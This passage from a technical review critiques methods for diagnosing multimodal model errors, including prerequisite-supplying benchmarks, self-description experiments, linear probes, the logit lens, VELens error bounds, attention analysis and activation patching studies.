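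The example shows why S is only a bound. Out of 100 instances, the model gets 27 right without help and 65 right when given the viewpoint. If the extra text never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, it corrects 38 of the 73 failures, a share of 0.52. If it makes all 27 correct answers wrong, it must correct 65 of the failures, a share of 0.89. The true share lies between these values, and the two accuracies alone can't narrow the range.

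The researchers ran each instance with and without the supplied answer, so they could also have directly counted the failures that became successes with it. Some failures would have become successes on a second attempt even without the supplied answer, because the models sample their words at random. Repeating the run without the answer would show how many.

The proofs rest on an assumption called exogeneity. In its usual form, it means that nothing influences both the cause and the outcome, so cases observed in a given state turn out as they would if a researcher had imposed that state. Hu and colleagues justify it differently. They argue that nobody can reliably observe whether a model has solved a step while working on the whole task, so they equate solving the step with receiving its answer:

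P(correct | step solved) = P(correct | do(answer supplied)).

If "step solved" only means that the prompt contained the answer, this holds by design, because the researchers decide what goes in the prompt. The proofs require nothing more, so the bounds are valid for the effect of inserting text.

If "step solved" means that the model worked out the viewpoint itself, the equation may well be false. The scenes in which it succeeds may also be clearer in other ways, which would make the final answer easier. The model may also rely more on a written statement of the viewpoint than on its own estimate. The difficulty of observing a step does not justify assuming that the two probabilities match.

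S is therefore a bound on how often telling the model the viewpoint would correct a failure, but it does not show how often a misjudged viewpoint caused one. Likewise, if a model answers the cone question correctly after reading where the two objects are, any of the three suspected causes could have produced its original error.

CADET's data could help narrow down the cause, because the models also answered each smaller question on its own. If supplying the viewpoint in text corrected just as many failures in scenes where the model had already identified the viewpoint correctly, that would suggest the text helps in some way other than providing information the model failed to see. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a model may answer a question correctly on its own and still not use the answer in the larger task.

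### What else the inserted text can do

Some prerequisites nearly give away the answer. In one CADET task, the model has to add up the numbers on top of several dice, usually about seven, and the prerequisites include the number on each die. Once the model has these numbers, it can add them up without the picture. In the maze task, every step has the same correct answer, the right exit. Supplying an earlier answer would have revealed it, so Hu and colleagues supplied the path so far instead.

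This complicates the comparison between types of step. The benchmark defines cognitive steps as those that operate "on already extracted facts", so supplying those facts was likely to help cognitive steps most. They also have more prerequisites than perception steps, 2.7 on average against 1.0. But this difference can't fully explain their larger gain, because temporal steps have almost as many prerequisites (2.6) and gained only half as much.

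Inserted text can help even when it doesn't supply the missing fact. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy for all 12 models on perception and spatial steps, but raised it for 10 of the 12 on cognitive steps. GPT-5.4 Nano's accuracy, for example, rose from 0.26 to 0.38. The inserted answers may have been less wrong than the models' own, because the researchers chose wrong numerical answers close to the truth, for instance within 2 of a correct value of 5. Another possible explanation is that the inserted questions showed the models how to break the task down.

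To test whether the questions alone act as a scaffold, Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma 4 31B the intermediate questions without answers. Average accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.58, compared with 0.71 when correct answers were included as text and 0.74 when the drawings were also included. The questions alone thus produced about a quarter of the full gain. On cognitive steps, correct answers in text raised accuracy by 0.26, while the questions alone added at most 0.06 on any type of step, so most of the cognitive gain in these two models depended on the answers.

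The scaffold seems to matter much more in long chains. In one task, the model follows movement rules, alternating between working out its position and predicting its next action. From the fourteenth step onwards, a history of wrong answers improved its prediction of the next action by about 0.30, roughly as much as a correct history did. With only correct histories tested, the improvement would have looked like proof that earlier mistakes were causing later ones.

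The split between cascading and intrinsic errors also depends on how finely the designers divide a task. Suppose they added "Which object is further to the right?" to the prerequisites of the cone question. Supplying that answer would correct nearly every error, so those errors would count as cascading even though the model had not changed.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are incomplete and do not describe the model's internal computation. A model might order traffic images by the movement of a single car, without ever estimating the camera's viewpoint, and still do better when told the viewpoint. In their appendix, they describe the results as the share of errors resolved by supplying the listed prerequisites, which is more accurate than the claim in their introduction that the method isolates an intrinsic deficit.

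### Testing perception and reasoning separately

An alternative is to test each ability separately and compare the results with performance on the whole problem. Chung, Joshi and colleagues do this in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) with MATHLENS, a set of 926 geometry problems. Each problem begins as a formal list of facts, such as the size of an angle. From this list, they generate a diagram, a complete description in words and about seven questions that each test whether the model can read one fact from the diagram.

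If a model fails the diagram problem, its results on two other tests determine the type of error. It is a perception error if the model solves the problem from the description but misses the questions about the diagram, and a reasoning error if it answers those questions but fails to solve the problem from the description. Failing both tests is a third category. If the model passes both, the error is "multimodal-specific".

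The description and the diagram contain the same facts, but Claude 4 Sonnet, with extended thinking, solved 84.1 per cent of the problems from descriptions and 64.4 per cent from diagrams. Training OVR-7B on written reasoning raised its accuracy from 38.9 to 66.2 per cent on descriptions, but only from 33.2 to 38.7 per cent on diagrams. Better reasoning did not remove whatever made the diagrams hard.

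The questions about single facts are a weaker test. Each has only two options, so a model that can read five of seven facts and guesses the other two will get all seven right a quarter of the time. On questions about parallel lines, the untrained version of OVR-7B scored 49.0 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The questions also contain information that the model would have to find in the diagram when solving the problem. For example, "Which angle has measure of 50?" reveals that there is a 50-degree angle.

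Some errors in the multimodal-specific category may therefore be ordinary perception errors that the easier questions didn't reveal. Chung and colleagues describe the category as a residual and say it may include trouble locating the relevant parts of a diagram. But they write that better perception or reasoning alone could not resolve such failures. This doesn't follow, because a model that picked out the right facts without a hint might avoid many of them.

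### When the model describes the picture first

Researchers can also let the model supply its own intermediate answer. *DISSECT*, by Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), has 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions and presents each one in five input modes. In the fifth, called the Model Oracle, the model describes the image and then answers from its description without seeing the image again. The first five rows below show these modes for the chemistry questions, and the last two show control experiments.

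| What the model receives | InternVL3-78B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 62.4% | 71.2% |
| Question only | 21.1% | 24.3% |
| Question written into the image | 53.4% | 62.4% |
| Image with human labels, and question | 74.6% | 79.1% |
| Its own description and question, no image | 68.9% | 72.0% |
| Its own description, question and image | 63.6% | 72.4% |
| Image and question, with step-by-step reasoning | 64.7% | 74.6% |

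InternVL3-78B, an open model, scored 6.5 points higher when answering from its own description of the image than from the image itself. All 14 open models in the published results gained, by an average of about 8 points in chemistry and 6 in biology, while the three closed models gained less than 1 point. Kukreja and colleagues infer that the open models can extract the relevant content from the image but fail to integrate it into their reasoning, and they attribute this failure to the projector and the attention between image and text.

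The projector is unlikely to be the cause of the failures on these questions. The model wrote its description from the same image through the same projector, so if the description was good enough to answer from, the information must have reached the language model at least once. In the control that kept the image in both passes, InternVL3-78B had the image as well as its description and lost most of the gain. The image therefore seems to interfere with the model's use of a description that would have been enough on its own.

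Longer reasoning also explains more of the gain than Kukreja and colleagues' upper estimate of a quarter. By their own figures, step-by-step reasoning accounted for 2.3 of the 6.5 points (35 per cent) for InternVL3-78B, and a thinking mode accounted for 3.5 of the 5.6 points (more than 60 per cent) for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

Descriptions and labels can reveal the answer here too. In one published example, the question is which functional group is circled, and the human label next to the circle gives the answer, "hydroxyl group". The model's sample description also names the group. In such cases, the model has answered the question when it was supposed only to describe the picture.

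Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, use image descriptions to challenge the common view that failure on abstract puzzles like those in ARC is a failure of reasoning. In these puzzles, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. In their pipeline, a model first describes each image separately, so that the descriptions can't reveal the rule by comparing images. A model then solves the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions.

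When GPT-4o did both stages, its accuracy rose from 8.1 to 20.1 per cent on Mini-ARC and from 62 to 73 per cent on Bongard-LOGO. On ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects activate a board, the accuracy of the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 rose from 22 to 34.5 per cent with its own descriptions and to 82.5 per cent with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o scored 93 per cent on ACRE without descriptions.

The ACRE result is good evidence that LLaVA-1.5 could infer most of these rules once it had an accurate description of the images. When a model's own descriptions improve its answers, better perception may not be the only reason, although Wang and colleagues say it must be. The descriptions also turn a crowded set of images into a list of named objects, which may make the rule easier to find, and they give the model more text to work with. Both models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may be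 different today.

They also estimate that about 80 per cent of failures stem from perception, based on labels that people assigned by reading the models' reasoning. This label applied to 103 of 120 sampled failures (86 per cent) before the researchers added descriptions, and to 62 of 96 (65 per cent) with each model's own descriptions. The labelling rule favours perception, because each failure is labelled by its earliest mistake and perceiving the examples comes first. If a model misreads an example and would have reasoned badly anyway, the failure counts only as one of perception.

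In the same counts, adding the models' own descriptions reduced perception errors by 41 but increased reasoning errors by 17, so total failures fell by only 24. On balance, reasoning errors replaced about two in five of the removed perception errors.

The formula for S lets us compare these experiments. The last column below gives the smallest share of failures that the supplied material must have rescued.

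| Test and model | Material supplied | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Failures rescued, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADET, image-ordering example | Correct viewpoint | 27% | 65% | 52% |
| MATHLENS, Claude 4 Sonnet | Full description in place of the diagram | 64.4% | 84.1% | 55% |
| DISSECT chemistry, InternVL3-78B | Its own description in place of the image | 62.4% | 68.9% | 17% |
| DISSECT chemistry, InternVL3-78B | Human labels on the image | 62.4% | 74.6% | 32% |
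| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | Its own descriptions | 8.1% | 20.1% | 13% |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | Its own descriptions | 22.0% | 34.5% | 16% |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o's descriptions | 22.0% | 82.5% | 78% |

The two ACRE rows start from the same failures by the same model, yet the share rises from 16 to 78 per cent with a better description. A low share may only mean that the supplied material was poor, and a high one may mean that it included part of the reasoning as well as the perceptual information, so neither figure measures how many of the original errors came from perception.

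## Finding visual information inside the model

Researchers can look in a model's activations to check whether the model already had the information that a hint or description supplies. They often find that information there even when the model's answer was wrong.

### How to read an activation

To train a probe for the traffic cone, a researcher starts with a large set of photographs labelled by the side the cone is on. The model processes each one, and the researcher saves a vector x from one layer and position, such as the word "cone" in the question. A linear probe then computes

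s = w · x + b,

which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b until s is positive for "right" and negative for "left", while the model itself stays unchanged. The researcher then measures accuracy on new photographs. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can find more complicated patterns, but it can also do more of the work itself.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output layer, which is normally applied only to vectors from the last layer, to a vector from an earlier layer and ranks the vocabulary by score. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, applied it to visual tokens that showed a plate. The top words were uninformative in the early layers, but "plate", "white" and "round" appeared from the middle layers onwards. In the models they studied, the image comes before the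 question and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so these words depend on the image alone.

A layer may contain the information even when the ranking is uninformative, because the output layer was trained to decode the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information in a different form. A trained probe can learn to decode other forms, but only those its design allows.

### Encoders that beat the models built on them

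In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared four vision encoders with full models that connected each encoder to the language model Vicuña v1.5. Training had changed only the projector, so each encoder was identical on its own and inside the full model.

Three of their six tasks show a reference point in one image and four candidate points in another. The model has to pick the candidate that marks the same part of a similar object, the same spot in a scene under different light or from another angle, or a part with the same function. The readout from the encoder picks the candidate whose patch vector is most similar to the reference point's. The other three tasks are to judge which of two objects is closer, match paintings by style, and find the image that shows a different object from the rest. The table gives averages over the four encoders.

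| Task | Chance | Encoder readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts | 25% | 43.5% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Matching points in a scene | 25% | 67.6% | 22.1% | 24.5% |
| Depth | 50% | 86.2% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Matching by function | 25% | 33.4% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Art style | 50% | 73.1% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Odd object out | 32.5% | 54.3% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

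The readout was more accurate than the full model on every task, and the image raised the full model's accuracy by at most 7 points. Only the depth readout needed a trained component. The other five use fixed comparisons of vectors, so they cannot have learned the task from labelled examples. But one encoder, SigLIP, scored 24.8 per cent on matching by function, which is no better than guessing.

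Fu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. The first is that the projector or the language model destroys the visual information. They applied their readouts at successive layers of the full model on four of the tasks and found little loss of accuracy, except in the last layer on some tasks. The information therefore survived through most of the network, at least at the positions of the visual tokens.

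The second explanation is that the models misunderstood the prompt. The researchers added up to ten trainable vectors to the start of the prompt and fitted them on 1,000 examples of each task. This helped only slightly, and more vectors brought little further improvement.

The remaining possible cause was the language model's ability to use the information. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, and they conclude that it is the bottleneck.

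This is good evidence that the language model could learn to use the visual information it received, but it does not show that the original errors came only from failing to use it. The readout is given the exact coordinates of the points and a suitable rule for comparing them, whereas the full model has to find the labelled points, work out the rule and reply with the right letter. Fine-tuning can teach all three skills. On matching by function, the models scored well below chance with and without the image, so their choice of letters or the format of their replies probably caused some of the errors.

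Fu and colleagues also argue that the models ignore images, because the models' answers follow similar patterns with and without them, but their measurements show exceptions. On the odd-object task, the total variation distance between the shares of answers that went to each letter and the correct shares was 0.386 with images and 0.195 without. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. The shares with and without images must therefore have differed by at least 0.191, so the images affected the answers, though they did not make them more accurate.

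The researchers also had to combine several images into one for the main comparison. On the odd-object task, they tested three models that accept separate images. Qwen-VL reached 43.0 per cent, while the other two stayed close to chance. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be different in current ones.

### When a probe learns the task itself

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes after the encoder, after the projector and at the output of the language model. On a test of dog breeds, probes of LLaVA-1.5 scored 91.9, 88.7 and 25.9 per cent at these three points, and the model's written answers scored 19.9 per cent.

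The probes had learned from labelled photographs of the breeds, while only 0.17 per cent of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. The encoder distinguishes the breeds, but the model may never have learned which names go with which visual patterns. In the related LLaVA-NEXT, increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of written answers from 31.0 to 49.4 per cent, while the encoder probe's accuracy hardly changed.

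Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels to check that a probe's accuracy comes from information in the activations rather than from learning the task from its training data. High accuracy on the real labels and low accuracy on the shuffled ones would suggest that the activations contain the relevant information. They take the idea of this control task partly from John Hewitt and Percy Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019).

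If every photograph gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new photographs, however powerful it is. Researchers therefore learn nothing about the probe from its low accuracy. Hewitt and Liang, who worked with text, instead gave each distinct word one random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so a powerful probe could memorise the labels and apply them to new sentences.

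A similar control for spatial relations would randomly assign "left" or "right" to each kind of object, so that every cone might count as "left" and every dog as "right". Suppose a probe identifies the true side in 90 per cent of new photographs. If the same kind of probe scores 88 per cent when trained on the random labels, the 90 per cent is weak evidence that the model represents sides, because the probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well. The evidence would be much stronger if the score on the random labels were only 55 per cent.

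Probes can also miss information. Chandhok and colleagues trained probes on the encoder to identify spatial arrangements from four options, and these probes scored only about 50 per cent. The researchers report that the models' written answers were correct more often than the probes of the encoder and projector, and they conclude that the encoders are weak at spatial relations. But unless the models guessed from the text, the information behind those correct answers must have passed through the encoder. The probes received the average of all patch vectors, which hides which patch each piece of information came from, so they may have lost the spatial information the task required.

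### Counts that the model does not report

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) used probes to study counting errors in two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models on images with one to nine objects. They trained three probes on the vector at the last text token. The first predicts the true count, the second predicts the model's answer, and the third predicts whether that answer is wrong.

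The true-count probes had an average F1 score above 80 per cent, except for the simplest design, which predicted the count as a single number. They also performed best in earlier layers than the probes for the model's own answer did. El-Shangiti and colleagues infer that the models often encode the correct count before giving a wrong one.

Rough arithmetic supports this for the weakest model, InternVL2-1B, which counted correctly in 26.5 per cent of images with varied colours and shapes. If a probe recovers the count in 80 per cent of those images, the probe must be right and the model wrong in at least 53.5 per cent of them, which is 73 per cent of the model's errors.

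The probes may be detecting the coloured area of the image rather than a count. The four synthetic datasets show objects of a fixed size, without overlaps, on a white background. When the objects also have the same shape, the coloured area is proportional to their number. Varying the size of the objects would separate the two possibilities. El-Shangiti and colleagues argue that the information is genuine because simple probes did about as well as complex ones, but a simple probe could also detect the coloured area.

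The error probe's results also need a baseline. For InternVL2-1B, the probe's F1 score was above 90 per cent. The model was wrong on about 74 per cent of the synthetic images, so if F1 measures how well the probe detects errors, always predicting "wrong" would score about 85 per cent.

To explain why a correct count doesn't reach the answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues compared the directions in activation space that the true-count and answer probes rely on, using a measure that is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was close to 0 for nonlinear probes and higher, but still limited, for linear ones. They take this as a sign that the true count and the answer occupy different directions. But two nonlinear probes can also reach different solutions to the same problem, so the low values would be stronger evidence if probes trained on the same labels from different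 random starting points were much more similar.

They then changed the activations of InternVL2-1B by adding a multiple of w_true − w_answer, the probe's weights for the true count minus its weights for the count the model had given. Accuracy on images with varied colours and shapes rose from about 27 to nearly 46 per cent, while random directions produced no comparable gain. The probe's direction can evidently influence the answer. But the researchers needed to know the true count to choose the direction, so the edit supplied the correct answer and could have worked even on images whose count the model had never encoded.

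### How many errors have the evidence encoded?

Veikherman and colleagues try to estimate what share of a model's errors occur even though its activations contain enough evidence for the correct answer. They call these visual-utilization failures and treat all other errors as visual-representation failures. They test LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 photographs and questions about the colour, material or shape of a named object. The model chooses its answer from a list of 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

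Their method, VELens, combines the logit lens with a small trained probe. Suppose the model calls a red traffic light green.

1. The logit lens ranks the vocabulary at each visual token inside a box that people have drawn around the traffic light. The model never receives this box.
2. At each token, the score is the share of words for other colours that rank below "red". If "red" outranks the words for eight of the ten other colours, the score is 0.8.
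3. The method averages the scores over the box, which gives one number per layer.
4. A logistic regression combines these numbers and decides whether the object has the attribute "red". It learned this from photographs in which people had marked attributes as present or absent.

A second probe tests whether the model has located the object. The most accurate version used attention from the object's name in the question to the patches inside and outside the box. VELens counts the evidence as encoded only if both probes give a positive result. On held-out photographs, the best combination had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

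The attribute probe receives only one number per layer, instead of the thousands in each activation vector, so it has little room to learn the task by itself. It also outperformed the other methods on colours, materials and shapes that were absent from its training data. These are useful safeguards, but the AUROC measures agreement with human labels for the photographs, because nobody can directly label whether the model's activations contain the evidence.

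VELens detected evidence for the correct answer in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. Allowing for mistakes by the probe, Veikherman and colleagues estimate that the true shares are at least 77.5 and 61.0 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a detection rate of 86.5 per cent for LLaVA's errors on unaltered images, without explaining why it differs from the 84.4 per cent figure.

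### From detection rates to bounds

Let u be the unknown share of errors in which the model encodes the evidence, and D the share in which the probe detects it. Let h be the probe's hit rate, the chance that it detects evidence that is encoded. Let r be its correct-rejection rate, the chance that it detects nothing when the evidence is not encoded.

Non-detections come from two groups: errors with evidence that the probe missed, and errors without evidence that it correctly rejected.

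1 − D = (1 − h)u + r(1 − u)

The first term cannot be negative, so 1 − D is at least r(1 − u). Rearranging gives the lower bound:

u ≥ 1 − (1 − D)/r.

Detections come from the same two groups, as hits and false alarms:

D = hu + (1 − r)(1 − u).

Dropping the false alarms gives D ≥ hu, and therefore the upper bound:

u ≤ D/h.

Veikherman and colleagues estimate the unknown values h and r by changing the photographs. They add noise to the object and use the non-detection rate to estimate r. They also blur everything around the object to make it stand out, and use the detection rate to estimate h.

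Suppose the probe detects evidence in 80 per cent of errors. It detects nothing in 90 per cent after the researchers hide the evidence, and it detects evidence in 95 per cent after they highlight it. The lower bound is 1 − 0.20/0.90, or about 77.8 per cent. The upper bound is 0.80/0.95, or about 84.2 per cent.

These bounds depend on what the paper calls the probe-dominance assumption. It requires the probe to reject evidence that is missing from the original activations at least as often as it does on the noisy photographs, and to detect evidence that is present in them at least as often as it does on the highlighted photographs.

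The argument for the first part is that noise hides the evidence imperfectly. At the chosen noise level of 30 per cent, people can still recognise the object, so the activations may still contain some evidence, and the probe should reject it less often than if there were none. But noise also removes misleading cues. If the model has recognised a banana without encoding its colour, that recognition is enough to move "yellow" up the ranking, and the probe will wrongly detect evidence of the colour. Noise that obscures the whole banana may prevent this false alarm, making the probe seem more reliable than it is on the original photograph. If the real value of r in the invented case is 0.60 instead of 0.90, the lower bound falls to 66.7 per cent.

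The second part fails if highlighting makes weak evidence easier for the probe to find. If the real hit rate is 0.85 instead of 0.95, the upper bound in the example rises to 94.1 per cent. Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that their highlighting had little effect and that the upper bound is not very informative. For LLaVA, highlighting raised detection only to 88.8 per cent.

The claim that the evidence is encoded in most errors requires a much weaker assumption than the full one. With the published detection rates, the lower bound for LLaVA stays above 50 per cent as long as the probe gives false alarms on fewer than about 69 per cent of the errors where the evidence is not encoded. For Qwen, the limit is 40 per cent. The LLaVA result is therefore quite robust to mistakes by the probe, and the Qwen result is less robust.

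### Readable by the probe but not by the model

VELens could overstate what the model had available even without a false alarm. The probe tests whether "red" looks like an attribute that is present, but it doesn't require "red" to outrank the model's answer. If "green" ranks first and "red" second at the traffic light, "red" still ranks above nine of the ten other colours, so the probe might accept both. The activations would then contain some evidence for the right answer but more for the wrong one. Running the same probe on the model's wrong answers would show how often this happens.

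The probe also receives the box around the traffic light, whereas the model has to find the light itself, in photographs that average more than 17 objects. The attention-based probe checks whether the model can locate the object, but only by testing whether attention favours the right region.

Later layers may also be unable to use the information that the probe finds. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 1) when the cone is on the right and (3, −1) when it is on the left. A probe that reads the second number will identify the side every time. If the next layer uses only the first number, which is 3 in both cases, the cone's side cannot affect the answer.

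Timing can have the same effect. The position that produces the answer can draw on a visual token only through attention in a later layer, so evidence that first forms in the last layer cannot affect the answer. In Qwen, evidence about colour became readable mainly near the end of the network. VELens combines all layers, so it could count such evidence as encoded even if the model had almost no opportunity to use it. However, the evidence may only appear to form late because the logit lens reads late layers best. The information could have been present earlier in another form.

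The estimates do not cover the traffic cone case. Veikherman and colleagues point out that detecting a cat and a dog separately does not show that the cat is to the left of the dog. Extending the estimates to spatial questions would require a probe for the relation between two regions.

### What attention can show

When a layer updates a token, attention weights determine how much the layer draws on each earlier token. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these weights to study multimodal models' errors on questions for which people had marked the relevant part of the image. In the deeper layers, the marked patches received more attention than the other patches, even when the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had perceived the evidence but failed to use it.

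They also measured how well attention picks out the marked patches. Across six models, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.80 when attention was averaged over the later half of the layers, and between 0.79 and 0.85 with the best tenth of the layers. Attention is therefore a fairly good guide to where the relevant evidence is. But these figures combine correct and wrong answers, and the comparison for wrong answers alone is an average, so neither shows how many of the wrong answers occurred with attention on the right patches.

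Attending to the right place doesn't mean the model read it correctly. The questions in the main test sets are about text in receipts, documents, infographics and photographs. A model could attend to the right line of a receipt and still read a 3 as an 8. That would be a failure of perception, but the attention weights could look the same as in a correct run.

Veikherman and colleagues found that attention in LLaVA revealed an object's location better than its attributes. A probe based on attention distinguished the object's region from the rest of the image almost perfectly, with an AUROC that rounds to 1.00, but scored only 0.83 on colour, 0.78 on material and 0.69 on shape. On these attributes, the probe based on the logit lens scored 0.97, 0.97 and 0.91. In the cone photograph, strong attention to the cone and the car would be compatible with all three suspected causes of the error.

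## Replacing internal activations to test what drives the answer

Activation patching is the usual way to test whether a model uses the information that a trained probe or the logit lens finds in its activations. Researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes.

Two recent studies of multimodal models used this method and seem to disagree. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) changed most of the answers it tested, while *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) changed almost none. Most of the disagreement comes from which activations each study copied and where it inserted them.

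### How patching works

Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" when a user asks whether a photograph contains a traffic cone. Causal tracing, a common form of patching, has four steps.

1. Clean run: the model processes the original photograph, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. Altered run: the model processes a changed version, such as the same photograph with heavy noise, and becomes less confident in "yes" or switches to "no".
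3. Patched run: the model processes the noisy photograph again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart from the clean run. All later steps work with the replacement.
4. Comparison: the researcher measures how far the output has moved back towards that of the clean run.

The researcher has to choose a layer, a token position and a component. The component can be the whole residual stream at that position, the output of the layer's attention or feed-forward part, or the output of a single attention head.

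The researcher also has to choose a measure. Some studies count changed answers. Others record the change in a word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, use a recovery rate based on the probability of "yes":

recovery rate = (P_patched − P_altered) / (P_clean − P_altered).

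If the probability of "yes" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.30 in the noisy run and 0.45 in the patched run, the patch has recovered a quarter of the loss, a recovery rate of 0.25. A count of changed answers would miss this effect, because the answer is still "no". But the recovery rate becomes unstable when the noise barely changes the probability. If noise lowers the probability only to 0.88 and the patch raises it to 0.92, the rate is 2.

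### Restoring and disrupting

The procedure above tests whether restoring an activation is enough to bring the answer back while the rest of the run stays altered. Researchers can also copy an activation from the altered run into the clean one. This disrupts the clean activation and tests whether the correct answer depends on it.

The two tests can disagree about the same component. Suppose two attention heads both carry the information that a cone is present.

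| How the model combines the heads | Restore one head in the noisy run | Disrupt one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough for "yes" | "Yes" returns | "Yes" stays |
| "Yes" requires both heads | "No" stays | "Yes" disappears |

In the first row, disruption has no effect because the other head is a backup, which is Mueller's problem of several sufficient causes.

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) patched activations in both directions in language models reading Python code that contradicted its own comments or names. They also cite earlier methodological work warning that the result can depend on the choice of the two inputs, the alteration, the size of the replaced part and the measure. The two multimodal studies differ in nearly all of these respects.

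| | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Run that receives the patch | A photograph with an altered colour, which the model usually answers correctly | A yes-or-no question that the model answers wrongly |
| Source of the replacement | The ordinary version of the same photograph | A different question with the opposite true answer |
| Positions replaced at one layer | All positions, all image positions, all text positions, or the last token | The first token, the last image token or the last text token |
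| Change counted | From the colour in the image to the usual colour | From the wrong answer to the right one |
| Answers changed | 60–84% with all positions, 0–1% with the last token | 0–2% |

### Copying a yellow banana into a blue one

When a user shows a model a picture of a blue banana and asks what colour it is, the image supports "blue" and the language prior supports "yellow". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied ten models on such conflicts. They applied the logit lens to the last token to find the crossover, the layer at which "blue" overtakes "yellow" and stays ahead. For colour, the average crossover came between 36 and 71 per cent of the way through the network, depending on the model.

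They then patched nine of the ten models, using 100 colour images for each. They saved the residual stream from a run on the yellow banana and inserted it into the run on the blue banana, at a layer near the crossover. For four of the models, the table shows how many of the 100 answers switched from the image's colour to the object's usual colour.

| Model | All positions | Image positions only | Text positions only |
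|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 (7B) | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2 (8B) | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Each layer works only from the residual stream it receives, so replacing that stream at every position makes the rest of the computation identical to the yellow-banana run. The model then gives the answer it would have given about the yellow banana. This holds exactly for the first word of the answer, but later words can also draw on values stored in the layers before the patch. Patching any other layer in the same way, or swapping the photographs, should have the same result. The flips in the first column therefore do not show that the layers near the crossover have a special role in the decision.

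The same reasoning explains why no answer switched in the other direction, from the usual colour to the image's colour, in 900 patched samples. A yellow banana gives the model no reason to start saying "blue". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues nevertheless take the lack of such switches as confirmation of a one-way causal effect.

Replacing the image and text positions separately is more informative. When the researchers replaced only the image positions, the text positions kept any information they had already received from the blue banana. In most models the answer still followed the replaced image almost as often as with a full replacement, so the later layers must still have been using colour information from the image positions. In the smaller Qwen2-VL, replacing the image positions alone produced only 70 per cent of the full effect, which suggests that some of the colour information had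 already moved to the text positions.

The text positions may still play a part in the answer, even though replacing them has almost no effect. If a researcher replaces only the text positions, the blue banana is still in the image positions, and later layers can read it again. The same applies to the last token. In the published examples, the researchers patched layers 12, 19 and 18 of three models whose average crossovers came at layers 13.5, 21.2 and 19.8. At the patched layers, "blue" had on average not yet overtaken "yellow" at the last token, so a patch at that position had little to remove.

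Although the study's title concerns failures, these patches mostly turn correct answers into wrong ones. They show that the models use the colour in the image when they answer "blue", but not what happens when a model is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow".

The evidence on those failures comes from measurements without intervention. The activations for the blue and yellow bananas differed by about as much when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly (the ratio of the two averages ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across models). Linear probes also decoded the colour with similar confidence in both cases. This makes it unlikely that the colour information is missing in most failures, but it doesn't show what overrode it.

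Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that, across seven models, success rate correlated strongly with the gap between the two colours' final-layer logits (rank correlation 0.847). The study counts a success when the image's colour has the higher final-layer logit, so this correlation largely follows from the definition.

### A null result that the design made likely

Zhang collected 200 wrong answers from each of three models on POPE's adversarial questions. Some of these questions ask about objects in the picture, and others ask about absent objects that often appear alongside them. Zhang counted an error as encoded if the logit lens ranked the right answer first at the last text position in at least one of the middle layers.

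To test whether the model used this signal, he paired each question the model had answered incorrectly with a donor question, which the model had answered correctly and whose true answer was the opposite. He copied one residual-stream vector from the donor's run into the run with the error and counted how often the answer became correct.

| Model | Errors with the right answer in a middle layer | Most corrections at any one layer and position | Upper 95% confidence limit |
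|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% | 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% | 0 of 44 | 8.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% | 1 of 50 | 10.6% |

Zhang concludes that the encoded answer is not causally active. He describes the results as far below his threshold of 5 per cent, but the upper confidence limits are all above it, so the data can't rule out an effect large enough to meet that threshold. With no corrections in 72 pairs, the limit would have fallen just below 5 per cent. The weakness is fairly small, because even a rate of 10.6 per cent would be far lower than the share of errors in which the lens found the right answer.

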